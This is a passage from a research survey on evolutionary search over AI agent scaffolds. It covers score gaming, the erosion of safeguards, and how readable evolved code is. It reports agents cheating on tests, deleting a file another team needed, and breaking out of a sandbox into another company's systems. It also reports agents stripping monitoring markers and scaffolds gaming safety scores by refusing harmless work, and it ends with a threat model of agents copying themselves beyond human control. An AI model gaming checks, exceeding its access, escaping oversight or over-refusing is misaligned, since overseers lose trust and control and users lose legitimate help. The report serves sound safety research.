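The model that writes the edits or solves the tasks affects how much gaming a search faces. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest and lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for the Claude models and Grok.

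| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Gray Swan counts more than tampering with a score as cheating. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Cheating rates also depend on the scenarios. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a UK government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The same month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

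Even a low rate can matter in a search, because the search makes many attempts and keeps the best. Suppose each edit has a 0.8% chance of gaming the score, the rate at which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in Gray Swan's tests. The chance of at least one such edit among 80 is

1 − 0.992⁸⁰ ≈ 0.47

If the agent lapses in 8% of attempts, the chance of at least one lapse during the search is more than 99%. Editing an agent differs from doing Gray Swan's tasks, so the true rates may be quite different. The calculation shows only that a search can make a rare lapse likely, and selection then favours the result.

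### Hidden tests and protected code

The simplest remedy is to limit the model's access to the scoring code. SIFT restricts which files an agent may write to and rejects any patch that touches the tests. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see and verifying that nothing outside the designated section has changed.

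Write protection would have stopped node 114 only if it had covered the code that wrote the markers. A safer design would have used a separate program, which the agent could not edit, to record tool calls. The general rule is to protect everything the score depends on, including the logs, clocks and helper functions that supply the scorer's data.

Held-out tests are the best defence against memorized answers and overfitting. An agent that returns the right results only for 2024 and 2028 will fail a hidden test on 1900. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that other agents don't use a cheat as an example. AIDE² goes further by using hidden test results to choose which agents survive.

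Hidden tests, however, miss an exploit if they share the flaw it relies on. The AI CUDA Engineer's memory exploit would have worked on new kernels too, as long as the same faulty code checked them. Extra retries would also raise the score on new tasks. Catching these cases requires a second evaluation with different code, or a person who investigates results that look too good. The outside reader who tested Sakana AI's kernels provided such a check.

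### Code checks and reviewers

Google Cloud also recommends automatic checks on the evolved program. One scans its structure for risky operations, such as commands that run other code. Another runs the program twice on the same input and compares the outputs to catch results that depend on chance. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably memorized its answers.

Such checks suit short mathematical functions better than coding agents, which need to run commands and open files. Lists of forbidden commands can also easily be incomplete. In the DeepMind experiment, the filter blocked four Lean commands but not the notation that let agents change a theorem's meaning.

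Part of the problem may lie in the formula for the score. AlphaEvolve users sometimes subtract a penalty for each broken rule:

objective = score − w × penalty

If breaking a rule adds 30 points to the score and carries a penalty of 10, gaming raises the total whenever the penalty's weight w is below 3. Google Cloud suggests a much larger weight or, if that fails, an instruction that any rule-breaking solution is invalid regardless of its score. An evaluator that rejects such solutions would be more reliable, since the instruction about markers achieved little with node 114.

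Asking models to review their own work gives mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested self-criticism, triggered either at random or by a sudden jump in the visible score. In some settings it lowered the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently lower the rate, and in some settings the rate rose.

In Vaid's experiments, a separate reviewer was better at detecting cheats and approved only 1 of 172. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one cheated anyway. A search with an archive should perhaps delete gamed variants as well as score them low, although Vaid did not test whether deleting them stops the copying.

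### Evaluators that evolve

If the evaluator is fixed, the search can keep finding weaknesses in it for as long as it runs. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve too. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

The search runs in periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one fixed evaluator grades every agent. If the agents write scientific papers, for example, the evaluator could be an AI reviewer. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the replacement test. After a replacement, the system erases every result that depended on the old evaluator, because scores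 from different evaluators are not comparable.

This arrangement corrected a bias toward AI-written papers that a paper-writing agent could exploit. A reviewer evolved by the ordinary method accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates. It still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time, slightly less often than the reviewer evolved by the ordinary method.

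In coding, the evolving reviewer supplements the tests. On held-out tasks from DeepSWE, the best agent evolved with the reviewer scored 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for one evolved without it. Both scores were based on tests, so the reviewer probably helped the search find better coding agents, but the result is little evidence about gaming.

An evolving evaluator does not protect the code around it. Iacob and colleagues keep the scoring and orchestration code fixed, and an agent that could alter it could bypass even a very good reviewer. The known answers also need to represent the work the agents will produce. If the human-written papers contain no example of a new trick, an evaluator can pass the replacement test without learning to recognize that trick. The pool of previously accepted papers helps, but rejecting all of them would also penalize good AI-written papers.

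For paper writing, four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best agent from the evolving search and 21.8% of those by the agent from the ordinary search. One of the four came from the evolving search itself, so it was not an independent judge. The strictest, an older reviewer with a fixed prompt, accepted only 5% of the first agent's papers and 1% of the second's. No human reviewers read the papers, so the evolving search's agent may have learned to write better papers, or only papers that AI reviewers prefer.

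## Whether people can read what evolves

Automatic checks catch only the exploits their designers thought of. Finding the others usually takes a person who reads the evolved prompts and code. Following what each line of a variant does is easier, often much easier, than explaining why it scores better than its parent or predicting what it will do on a task nobody has tried. The string-replacing editor is easy to read, explain and predict. Its code is short, it helps because the model makes fewer mistakes when it rewrites less, and it will predictably refuse to act if the target string appears twice.

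### Prompts that work for no visible reason

Promptbreeder's winning GSM8K prompt is easy to read, as it is little more than the word "SOLUTION", but Fernando and colleagues don't explain why PaLM 2-L did better with it than with careful instructions. Perhaps the model continued the text as if it were an answer key. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, one of the two winning prompts was the even stranger "You know what's cool? A million dollars." For commonsense questions, both winning prompts told the model to solve a math word problem. The search had started from a description of that task, apparently by mistake, yet the evolved pair scored 85.4%, compared with 77.9% for a hand-written planning prompt.

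The long prompts for recognising hate speech are easier to review. They contain advice that humorous or satirical speech may not count, so a reader can expect more lenient verdicts on jokes. A reader can also notice that the definition covers race, religion, sex, sexual orientation and national origin but omits disability, which appears a few lines later among the possible targets. Only testing can show how the model handles that contradiction, or which sentences produced the nine-point gain.

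Evolved prompts can also become meaningless, as they often did when Promptbreeder evolved worked examples along with them. After 1,600 mutations on AddSub, the prompts were "The mutant" and "mutant", and a worked example about seashells began with instructions for a video game in which a mutant chases the player. The system still scored 87.1%, close to the 87.8% it scored without examples. Fernando and colleagues think the examples affected fitness more than the prompts did, which would explain why the prompts could change so freely.

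Searches that assemble a prompt from individual word fragments produce even less natural text. In *Unnatural language processing* (2023), a small language model was better at naming a place's continent when the place name was followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" than by "belongs to the continent of". The paper does not explain why. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that such prompts consist mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns. They could also tell these prompts from natural ones using a small part of the model's internal activity. A developer with access to the model might therefore be able to detect an unnatural prompt without understanding it.

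Promptbreeder and GEPA are less likely to produce such strings because a language model writes their mutations. But a prompt written in ordinary words may still work for a different reason than its wording suggests.

### Two programs that experts tried to explain

FunSearch, the system that found the large cap set, also evolved rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. Items arrive one at a time, and the rule must choose a bin for each without knowing what comes next. FunSearch's designers said its programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) checked this in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* by working out how two of the rules behave.

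The first rule, c12, handles items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. It is a chain of conditions on the space that would remain in a bin. In effect, it chooses a tight fit that leaves at most 7 units free. If no bin fits that tightly, it chooses the first bin that would still have more than 21 units free, which may be an empty one. Ten lines of the program never affect the result.

The likely explanation depends on a fact that isn't in the code, which is that no item is smaller than 20. A bin with 15 units left can therefore never receive another item, and those units are wasted. Leaving more space open should help only if many more items are coming. The experiments fit this account, since c12 did about 2% better on lists of 500 items than the standard rule of always choosing the tightest fit, but worse on lists of fewer than 90.

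The second rule, c14, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. It computes a score for each bin from a formula with squares and cubes, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. It is hard to see why a bin's neighbour should matter. Herrmann and Pallez could not understand this step by reading the code and needed several sets of experiments to learn what the rule did. Their analysis led them to a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers that performs better and works in more cases.

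Agents should be harder to predict than either rule, because their behaviour also depends on the frozen model's replies. An agent's code mainly determines what the model receives and what happens to those replies, whereas c12's code determines all of its behaviour.

### Misleading names and comments

Hu and colleagues argue that agents written in code are easier to interpret than those in other search spaces, such as networks, because people can often read code. They say this helps with debugging and safety. The argument seems right, if incomplete. Anyone who reads the code of their best ARC agent can find the line that turns the reviewers' feedback into a jumble of words. That fault would be much harder to find in a table of connection weights.

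The names the meta agent gave its designs are less reliable. The agent with the jumbled feedback is called "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". Two of the three best agents on MGSM are called "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop" and "Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop". "Multimodal" normally means combining text with images or sound, but MGSM consists of written math problems. Hu and colleagues renamed one of the ARC agents because its original name was confusing. The meta agent chooses a name before the agent has run, so the name at best describes what the agent was planned to do.

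Comments in code can be wrong too, and a reviewer who trusts them can miss a fault. In node 6 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the less successful attempt at a finer editor, a function is described as checking that the text around an edit remains intact. The code that Zhang and colleagues published instead compares the first three lines of the whole file before and after the edit, then the last three, and cancels the edit if either group has changed too much. An attempt to add a new function at the end of a file would therefore usually fail, and the agent would have to overwrite the whole file. This may be one reason for node 6's low score, although Zhang and colleagues do not mention it.

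### Reviewing a lineage

Evolved agents are easier to review when the archive stores every change. Zhang and colleagues keep the differences between each parent and child, so a reviewer can read one change at a time and compare the scores before and after it. If an agent misbehaves, the reviewer can test its ancestors to find the change responsible, then return to the last good version. In a lineage of 64 changes, this takes six tests if the reviewer tests the middle ancestor and halves the range each time, provided that the fault persists once it appears. Many lineages are short enough to read in full. For example, only six changes separate the best SWE-bench agent from the first one.

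Reviewers of larger archives need some kind of map. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) plots each program as a point and links parents to their children. Programs with similar code structure lie close together, so a reviewer can see where a search has stalled or jumped to a new design.

However, a record of changes may not show what a change does, because the effect can depend on code elsewhere. The edit that removed node 114's markers was fully visible, but its comment described only a change of format. To see the problem, a reviewer had to know that a checking function outside the agent's files searched for those markers.

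Language models can review far more changes than people can. When Pelleriti and colleagues checked a model's edit labels by hand, its set of labels exactly matched the human reader's for 74.5% of edits. But such labels describe only the kind of edit, so a model might well have labelled the marker change as mere reorganisation. SIFT's judge, which compares agents' code, provided more than a label when it flagged that a top-scoring agent's main new feature was off by default.

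It is unclear how often human reviewers would catch such problems. Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues inspected their agents' code, but neither team measured how many problems such inspections miss. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in evolved agents and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Whether programs grow harder to read

Genetic programming has a long-standing problem called bloat, in which programs keep getting longer without getting better. Suppose a program has to compute x + y, and evolution produces x + y + 0 × (z − 3). The extra part doesn't change the result, so selecting programs by their results doesn't remove it. It may even make the program's children more likely to keep their parent's score, because if half of a program is useless, about half of all random mutations fall there and do no harm.

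Language models show a similar tendency. In *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), a language model designs part of a search for formulas that fit data. The model tended to write overly long or intricate code, and limiting this made the code easier to interpret and the search more effective. Van Stein and colleagues also found that code tended to become more complex with repeated prompting, which sometimes hurt performance.

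Programs grew only modestly in EvoTrace, the collection of 121 recorded runs. In the 59 math runs, the best program ended at a median of 1.33 times its starting length. In the 62 runs on contest problems, which began with long programs, the ratio was about 1.0. The number of numerical constants in the math programs rose faster, to 1.70 times the starting number. A constant such as 0.99992 is easy to read but hard to explain, because nothing in the code shows why it works better than 0.9999.

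These figures describe short lineages. Programs grew by a factor of 1.33 over the typical six steps, or about 5% per step. At that rate, a program would be about 11 times as long after 50 steps. There is no evidence that growth continues at that rate, but the modest growth in these lineages is only weak evidence that programs would stay short in much longer searches.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, followed 15 models as they repeatedly extended their own programs. In one problem, a tool that searches Python files later had to handle other languages and more complex patterns. At each stage, the agent received the new requirements and its earlier code but not its earlier conversation, much as a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherits only files. One of the two measures, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. The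 other, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It gives each function a weight:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines each with a CC of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others have 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

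Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and it deteriorated faster. Instructions to write clean code lowered initial verbosity by up to a third, but the code then deteriorated just as quickly. These results are only indirect evidence about evolved agents, because the experiment involved no selection and its requirements kept changing, whereas a scaffold search usually keeps the same tasks.

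### Selection and readable code

Benchmark scores normally don't depend on how readable an agent's code is, so selection doesn't favor an agent with clear code over one that solves the same tasks with code nobody can follow. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex logic that people cannot interpret.

Language models learned to program largely from code that people wrote for other people, and their edits usually come with sensible names and comments. Mutation may therefore keep code readable even if selection does not. This is a good reason to expect most single edits to be readable, but a weaker one for long lineages, because the models in SlopCodeBench had also learned from human code and their programs still deteriorated.

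When agents edit their own code, selection may also indirectly favour clear code, since an agent that cannot follow its code is more likely to break it. But the code only has to be clear to the model, and the nonsense prompts show that a model can use text that means nothing to people.

Designers could instead subtract a complexity penalty from the score, but it is hard to find a measure that matches human understanding. The main function of c12 has ten conditions and a CC of 11, so it would count as eroded under Orlanski and colleagues' measure. The shorter c14 has no branches and would pass, although it was the one experts could not explain by reading.

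## What happens to safeguards that the score ignores

Selection by benchmark score can neglect safety, just as it neglects readable code. Suppose a coding agent's prompt includes an instruction to ask the user before deleting a file. The benchmark runs every task in a disposable copy of a project, where deletions do no lasting harm, so the instruction never raises the score. It may lower it, because asking takes time and nobody answers.

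The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of an agent's safeguards consist of text in its prompts or scaffold code.
2. Mutation can delete or weaken that text.
3. The score does not reward these safeguards, and may penalise them.
4. Selection will therefore not preserve them.

A safeguard in the prompt can make an agent much safer. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would adopt software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. Qwen3-235B refused 7.28% of the time, and 69.0% of the time when the prompt told it to refuse unsafe projects. A mutation that dropped this instruction would remove most of the protection, and most benchmarks would not penalize the loss because they count only solved tasks. Mutation can reach such text, as it did when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed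 invented tool use.

A safeguard that selection does not preserve can still survive if mutations leave it unchanged. The language model that writes the mutations may rarely propose deleting a safety rule.

### Neglect and active selection

Biologists call it relaxed selection when a trait stops mattering for survival. In a dark cave, a fish with damaged eyes leaves as many offspring as one with good eyes, so mutations that damage eyes slowly accumulate. But eyes also use energy, so fish with smaller eyes may leave more offspring, which is active selection against eyes. Either process can produce blind fish, but active selection is usually faster.

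An agent can lose a safeguard by chance or through selection. Suppose 2% of edits remove the instruction to ask before deleting, no edit restores it, and the score is the same without it. The chance that a lineage still has the instruction after k edits is then 0.98ᵏ, which is 89% after six edits and 36% after 50. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent is six edits away from its first. If removing the instruction raises the score, selection favours the variants without it, and the loss can come much sooner.

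*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested both processes in 411 small searches, most of which lasted eight generations. In 393 of them, every new version deleted one of the agent's four written safeguards, chosen at random. A rule then determined whether to keep the new version, usually by comparing it with its parent on 40 tasks.

In one set of searches, the agent used simulated apps and kept notes with login details. On some tasks, the notes contained another user's working password, which the agent did not need. The safeguards included labelling each note with its owner and checking a password against the requester's own. Deleting a safeguard hardly changed the number of tasks solved, but chance often raised the score, so a rule that kept any higher-scoring version accepted 48% of the deletions. Five of the six searches with this rule ended with an unprotected agent, and four of those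 agents had no safeguards left. A rule that required a statistically significant improvement accepted 4% of the deletions, and all six searches that used it kept their protection.

The significance test failed to preserve safeguards when they reduced the number of tasks the agent could solve. In a second environment, the agent had only three steps per task to clear out old data. It solved 30% of the harmless tasks with all four safeguards and all of them with none. Of 20 proposals to delete the instruction to ask the data's owner first, 15 passed the test. Across three models, 13 of 18 searches lost their protection.

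So and colleagues approximate the chance that a rule accepts a deletion as

P(accept) ≈ Φ( g√n / σ − c )

Here g is the average gain in success from the deletion, n is the number of tasks, and σ is the standard deviation of the per-task difference in success. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The constant c is 0 for the simple rule and about 1.64 for the significance test. If the deletion doesn't change average success, the simple rule accepts it about 50% of the time and the significance test about 5%. If the deletion raises average success by 10 points and σ is 0.4, the significance test accepts it 47% of the time with 40 tasks and 94% of the time with 160.

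More testing, the usual remedy for evaluation noise, therefore makes the search more likely to discard a safeguard that lowers the score. In the experiments, when a safeguard lowered the score by 15 points, all six searches that used 20 tasks per comparison kept their protection, and all six that used 40 tasks lost it.

### Safeguards that overlap

A designer could add a test for harm to the selection rule. This works well when each safeguard prevents a different harm, but less well when several prevent the same one. In the password environment, deletions that left another effective safeguard in place caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left the agent unprotected.

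A rule that checked for harm in 120 extra runs kept all six searches protected, but a single deletion would have removed that protection from five of the six final agents. On Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, the final agents misused passwords in 21% of runs. The original model could rely on any of several safeguards, while the weaker one depended mainly on the owner labels. Reusing a scaffold with another model can therefore expose a loss that no test on the first model would have shown.

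The researchers supplied the deletions in these experiments, so the results show how selection affects deletions but not how often they occur. In 18 other searches, a model freely rewrote the scaffold to make it cheaper to run. It seldom deleted a whole safeguard and more often trimmed the checks inside one. Seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check.

Three runs of the prompt optimizer GEPA, scored only on solved tasks, gave a milder result. GEPA proposed two edits that relaxed a password rule but accepted neither. All three final scaffolds kept the rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the template for notes into an instruction to log in with the stored password. This did no harm with the original model, but with Qwen3-30B the two agents misused passwords in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the starting scaffold. The numbers are small,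 but they suggest that an edit elsewhere in a scaffold can weaken a safety rule even when the rule's wording is unchanged.

### The misevolution experiments

The best-known evidence that safeguards erode comes from Shao and colleagues, who use "misevolution" for harmful side effects of an agent's self-improvement. In their workflow experiment, the one most relevant to scaffold evolution, they ran AFlow, a search over agent code, for 20 iterations on the short programming problems of HumanEval, using a frozen Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct model. The search started from an agent that made a single model call. They then gave 160 requests for malicious code to both the starting agent and the best evolved one.

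| Measure | First agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) | Evolved agent with safety instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Produced the malicious code | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The evolved agent looks harmless. It writes three solutions independently, then calls the model again to choose one. In one case, the model chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages pretending to. Choosing the most complete solution is good practice on ordinary programming problems. The researchers added a safety instruction to the choosing step (last column), but it recovered only a small part of the loss.

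A simple calculation shows how much the choice among three answers could matter. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of a refusal, and the last call always preferred an answer to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

This is close to the observed 5.6%. But the model ran with little randomness, so its three attempts were probably far from independent, and other changes to the agent may have contributed.

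The result is strong evidence that a search for better code can make an agent less safe. It is weaker evidence for the argument about written safeguards, because the starting agent apparently had none and its refusals came from the model's training. The experiment also covered only one search with one model, and it did not test the unsuccessful variants. If those variants refused just as rarely, the cause would be the added steps in general, not selection for high scores.

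Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write their own tools. In each of 25 cases, the agent first received a harmless task for which it might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. It then received a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive that could place files outside its folder. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool was insecure or because they used it carelessly. The experiment shows that an agent can save a flaw and reuse it, which is a form of inheritance. It doesn't show that evolution makes flaws more common, because it had no selection step and no comparison with agents that wrote no tools.

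The study's other results do not involve scaffold selection. Some concern models that retrain themselves, which changes the weights, and others concern agents that accumulate memories of past tasks, with no variants competing on a score. Follow-up work in 2026 has stayed mostly in these areas. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points during retraining, and *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines memory. Nobody appears to have repeated the workflow experiment.

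### Refusals in a frozen model

Scaffold evolution cannot rewrite refusals that training has built into a frozen model's weights, but it can change when they apply.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent tries again when its patch is empty. A refusal also leaves an empty patch, so this agent would treat it as a failed attempt and retry up to twice. Retrying is sensible for software repair, and a reviewer looking for deleted safety rules would find nothing wrong with it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a 750-task study of agents that act in physical settings, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

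### Searches in which safety did not decline

Selection for capability does not always make agents less safe. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) describe a search based on ADAS that can reward capability, safety or both. They tested safety with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's defences, and another model judged the answers. Three starting scaffolds answered between 17.8% and 55.6% of these requests safely. After searches that rewarded only capability, the three best scaffolds answered between 39.4% and 58.0% safely. Three scaffolds from the original ADAS work answered between 57.0% and 76.4% safely.

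The difference from the AFlow result may come from the tasks. ADAS scaffolds evolved to give short answers, often a single letter or number, which leave little room for dangerous instructions. An agent evolved to write complete programs tends to give long, complete answers.

*Harmony Harness* also reports a search that rewarded working code and ignored its security. On the two benchmarks, security rose by 3.3 and 3.6 points on the search tasks and fell by 3.4 and 7.1 points on held-out tasks of a less familiar kind. Each set had about 30 tasks, so these changes amount to one or two tasks and are consistent with no effect.

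A broader audit of published runs, *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), used GPT-5.6 Luna to look for edits that broke rules, such as those on permissions, accurate records and complete tests. The model flagged at least one edit in 84.6% of ADAS iterations, 63.1% of Darwin Gödel Machine iterations and 18.3% of AFlow iterations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final best agents contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits, some of them from the first ten iterations.

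These rates are probably too high. In a test with known answers, Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. At that rate, a change made up of ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. But the harmless edits in the test closely resembled bad ones, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. The persistence of early edits fits the idea that selection does not remove faults the score ignores. However, many of the flagged edits concern record-keeping rather than protection from harm.

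### Rewarding safety

Rosser and Foerster's main experiment included safety in the score. The meta agent produced ten new scaffolds in each of 20 generations. The search grouped similar designs and drew parents from each group's Pareto front. A scaffold was on the front if no other scaffold in its group beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other. The table compares the safest starting scaffold with the evolved scaffold that had the best overall scores.

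| Benchmark | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before (%) | Safety after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 71.4 | 62.0 | 40.8 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 79.2 | 84.0 | 40.8 | 84.4 |
| GPQA | 30.8 | 36.8 | 40.8 | 49.2 |

Average safety rose from 40.8% to 73.2%, which Rosser and Foerster report as a 79.4% improvement. Capability stayed the same or improved on MMLU and GPQA, but their claim that it did so overall doesn't hold for DROP, where the scaffold scored 9 points below the safest starting scaffold and 16 below the most capable one.

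The search also produced scaffolds that gamed the safety score. One reached 95.2% by refusing almost anything outside its own kind of task. It scored 49.6% on a separate helpfulness test, where the starting scaffolds scored 85% or more. The researchers excluded such scaffolds from the comparison, but a search without a helpfulness test might well have selected one.

Safety gains can also fail to carry over to new tasks. When Meta-Harness searched for code that was both working and secure, security rose by 16.6 points on one benchmark's search tasks but by only 3.3 on held-out tasks with new types of crash. Harmony Harness, which keeps separate scaffolds for different balances of the two goals, gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 on the held-out tasks. Setting a fixed minimum for security did little in the same framework, because the search doesn't reward more security once a scaffold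 meets the minimum.

Researchers can also select directly for defeating a safeguard. When Rosser and Foerster rewarded unsafe answers, the best evolved scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the harmful requests, only slightly more than the least safe starting scaffold (76.8%). Evolutionary search has also found inputs that make models answer requests that developers trained them to refuse.

Such searches show that selecting prompts can defeat safeguards, but not that safeguards erode when selection aims at something else. A harmful answer doesn't raise the score in a search for better software repairs, so that search is not especially likely to find the same inputs. Similar pressure would arise only if a safeguard interfered with the search's own tasks, as the instruction to ask the owner did.

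### Keeping safeguards out of reach

Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each new agent must pass. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its own scaffold and describes a system that keeps its safeguards in parts the agent cannot modify.

So and colleagues tried a simple version of this by restoring the original safety text after every edit. In the data-clearing environment, protecting only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six searches safe, even as they deleted surrounding safeguards that lowered the score. Success on harmless tasks fell by 5 points. In the password environment, the protected rules also survived, but one search added a tip elsewhere in the prompt that discouraged extra account checks.

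## Benchmark scores and survival as two kinds of fitness

In all the searches described so far, people chose the score, and a program they had written copied the variants that scored well. If AI agents copied themselves outside human control, nobody would set a score or decide which variants to copy. A variant would become common only by leaving more lasting copies than its rivals.

"Fitness" therefore has two meanings here. A benchmark score is a number assigned by an experimenter, who also makes and pays for the copies. Survival fitness is the number of copies a variant leaves that work long enough to make copies of their own. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) calls this "realized reproductive fitness" and distinguishes it from the scores in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Even in that system the two can diverge, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents.

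### How the two differ

| | Benchmark score | Survival fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the copies | The experimenters' program | The agents |
| Who pays | The experimenters | Each agent has to obtain its own computation |
| Feedback | After a test, usually within hours | After copies have lasted or failed, perhaps weeks later |
| Broken variants | The search repairs or discards them | The parent loses what it spent on them |
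| Environment | Usually a fixed set of tasks | Rivals and defenders react |
| Past variants | An archive keeps them | They exist only while a copy does |

Failed modifications do much more harm when fitness means survival than when it means a benchmark score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, almost half of the children could no longer edit code, but the search continued from their parents. ADAS gives its meta agent up to five chances to repair a design that crashes. Suppose an agent outside a laboratory could make only two modified copies in its lifetime. If 51.3% of them worked, as in that run, it would leave 1.03 working copies on average, barely enough to replace itself, and those copies would need to do much more than edit code to survive.

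An archive also lets a search return to a low-scoring ancestor, even after 50 iterations, because a stored file takes up little space and doesn't have to compete. A population without stored copies can't return to a variant that has died out. If a variant starts with 100 agents and each agent leaves an average of 0.9 lasting copies, about 12 agents will remain after 20 generations and probably none after 50. A low-scoring variant would have to produce a better descendant before it died out. Agents could keep backups, but the backups would have to survive too, and a working agent would have to restart them.

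Survival also punishes bad luck more severely, because a score is an average while growth is a product. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a lineage whose members choose between two actions, a and b. In each generation, a succeeds with probability p, and otherwise b does. Members that chose the successful action leave m offspring each, and the rest leave none. If a share f of the lineage chooses a, its long-run growth rate is

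log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f equals p. Suppose p is 0.8 and m is 3. A benchmark that counted successful choices would favour always choosing a, which scores 80%. But a lineage that does so dies out the first time b succeeds, and has only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. A lineage that divides its members 80 to 20 scores just 68% on the benchmark, yet in the long run it grows by about 82% per generation. A search that kept the top scorer would pick the lineage that is bound to die out.

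### Programs that copy themselves

Biologists have studied survival fitness in software since the early 1990s. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory. The first program contained only instructions for copying itself. Random changes produced variants, and the system removed old or defective programs when memory filled up.

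Nobody scored the programs, but parasites evolved that exploited other programs' code or processor time, and some hosts became immune to them. A parasite that uses another program's copying instructions would fail a test that ran it alone, because its survival fitness depends on which other programs are present.

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a similar platform, Avida, in 1993. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a typical experiment. A grid of 3,600 cells starts with one program of 100 instructions, about 15 of which do the copying. Each new program lands in a neighbouring cell and replaces whatever was there, so the fastest copiers spread. The population goes through about 10,000 generations, with an average of 0.85 mutations per program per generation. By comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent was six changes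 away from its first agent.

According to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, mutations in Avida are copying errors in which a random instruction replaces the correct one. Researchers influence which programs succeed, but they don't pick the parents themselves. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that they choose computational tasks, such as adding two numbers, that earn a program extra processor time and so let it copy itself faster.

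Experiments in Avida also show that the fastest copier doesn't always win. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* cites experiments with high mutation rates in which slower programs that tolerated mutations well beat faster, more fragile ones. For example, a program that makes three copies, 40% of which work, would leave 1.2 working copies on average, while one that makes two copies, 80% of which work, would leave 1.6. By the same logic, an agent that often edits itself might gain more from a scaffold that is hard to break than from one that solves more tasks.

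### Digital Red Queen

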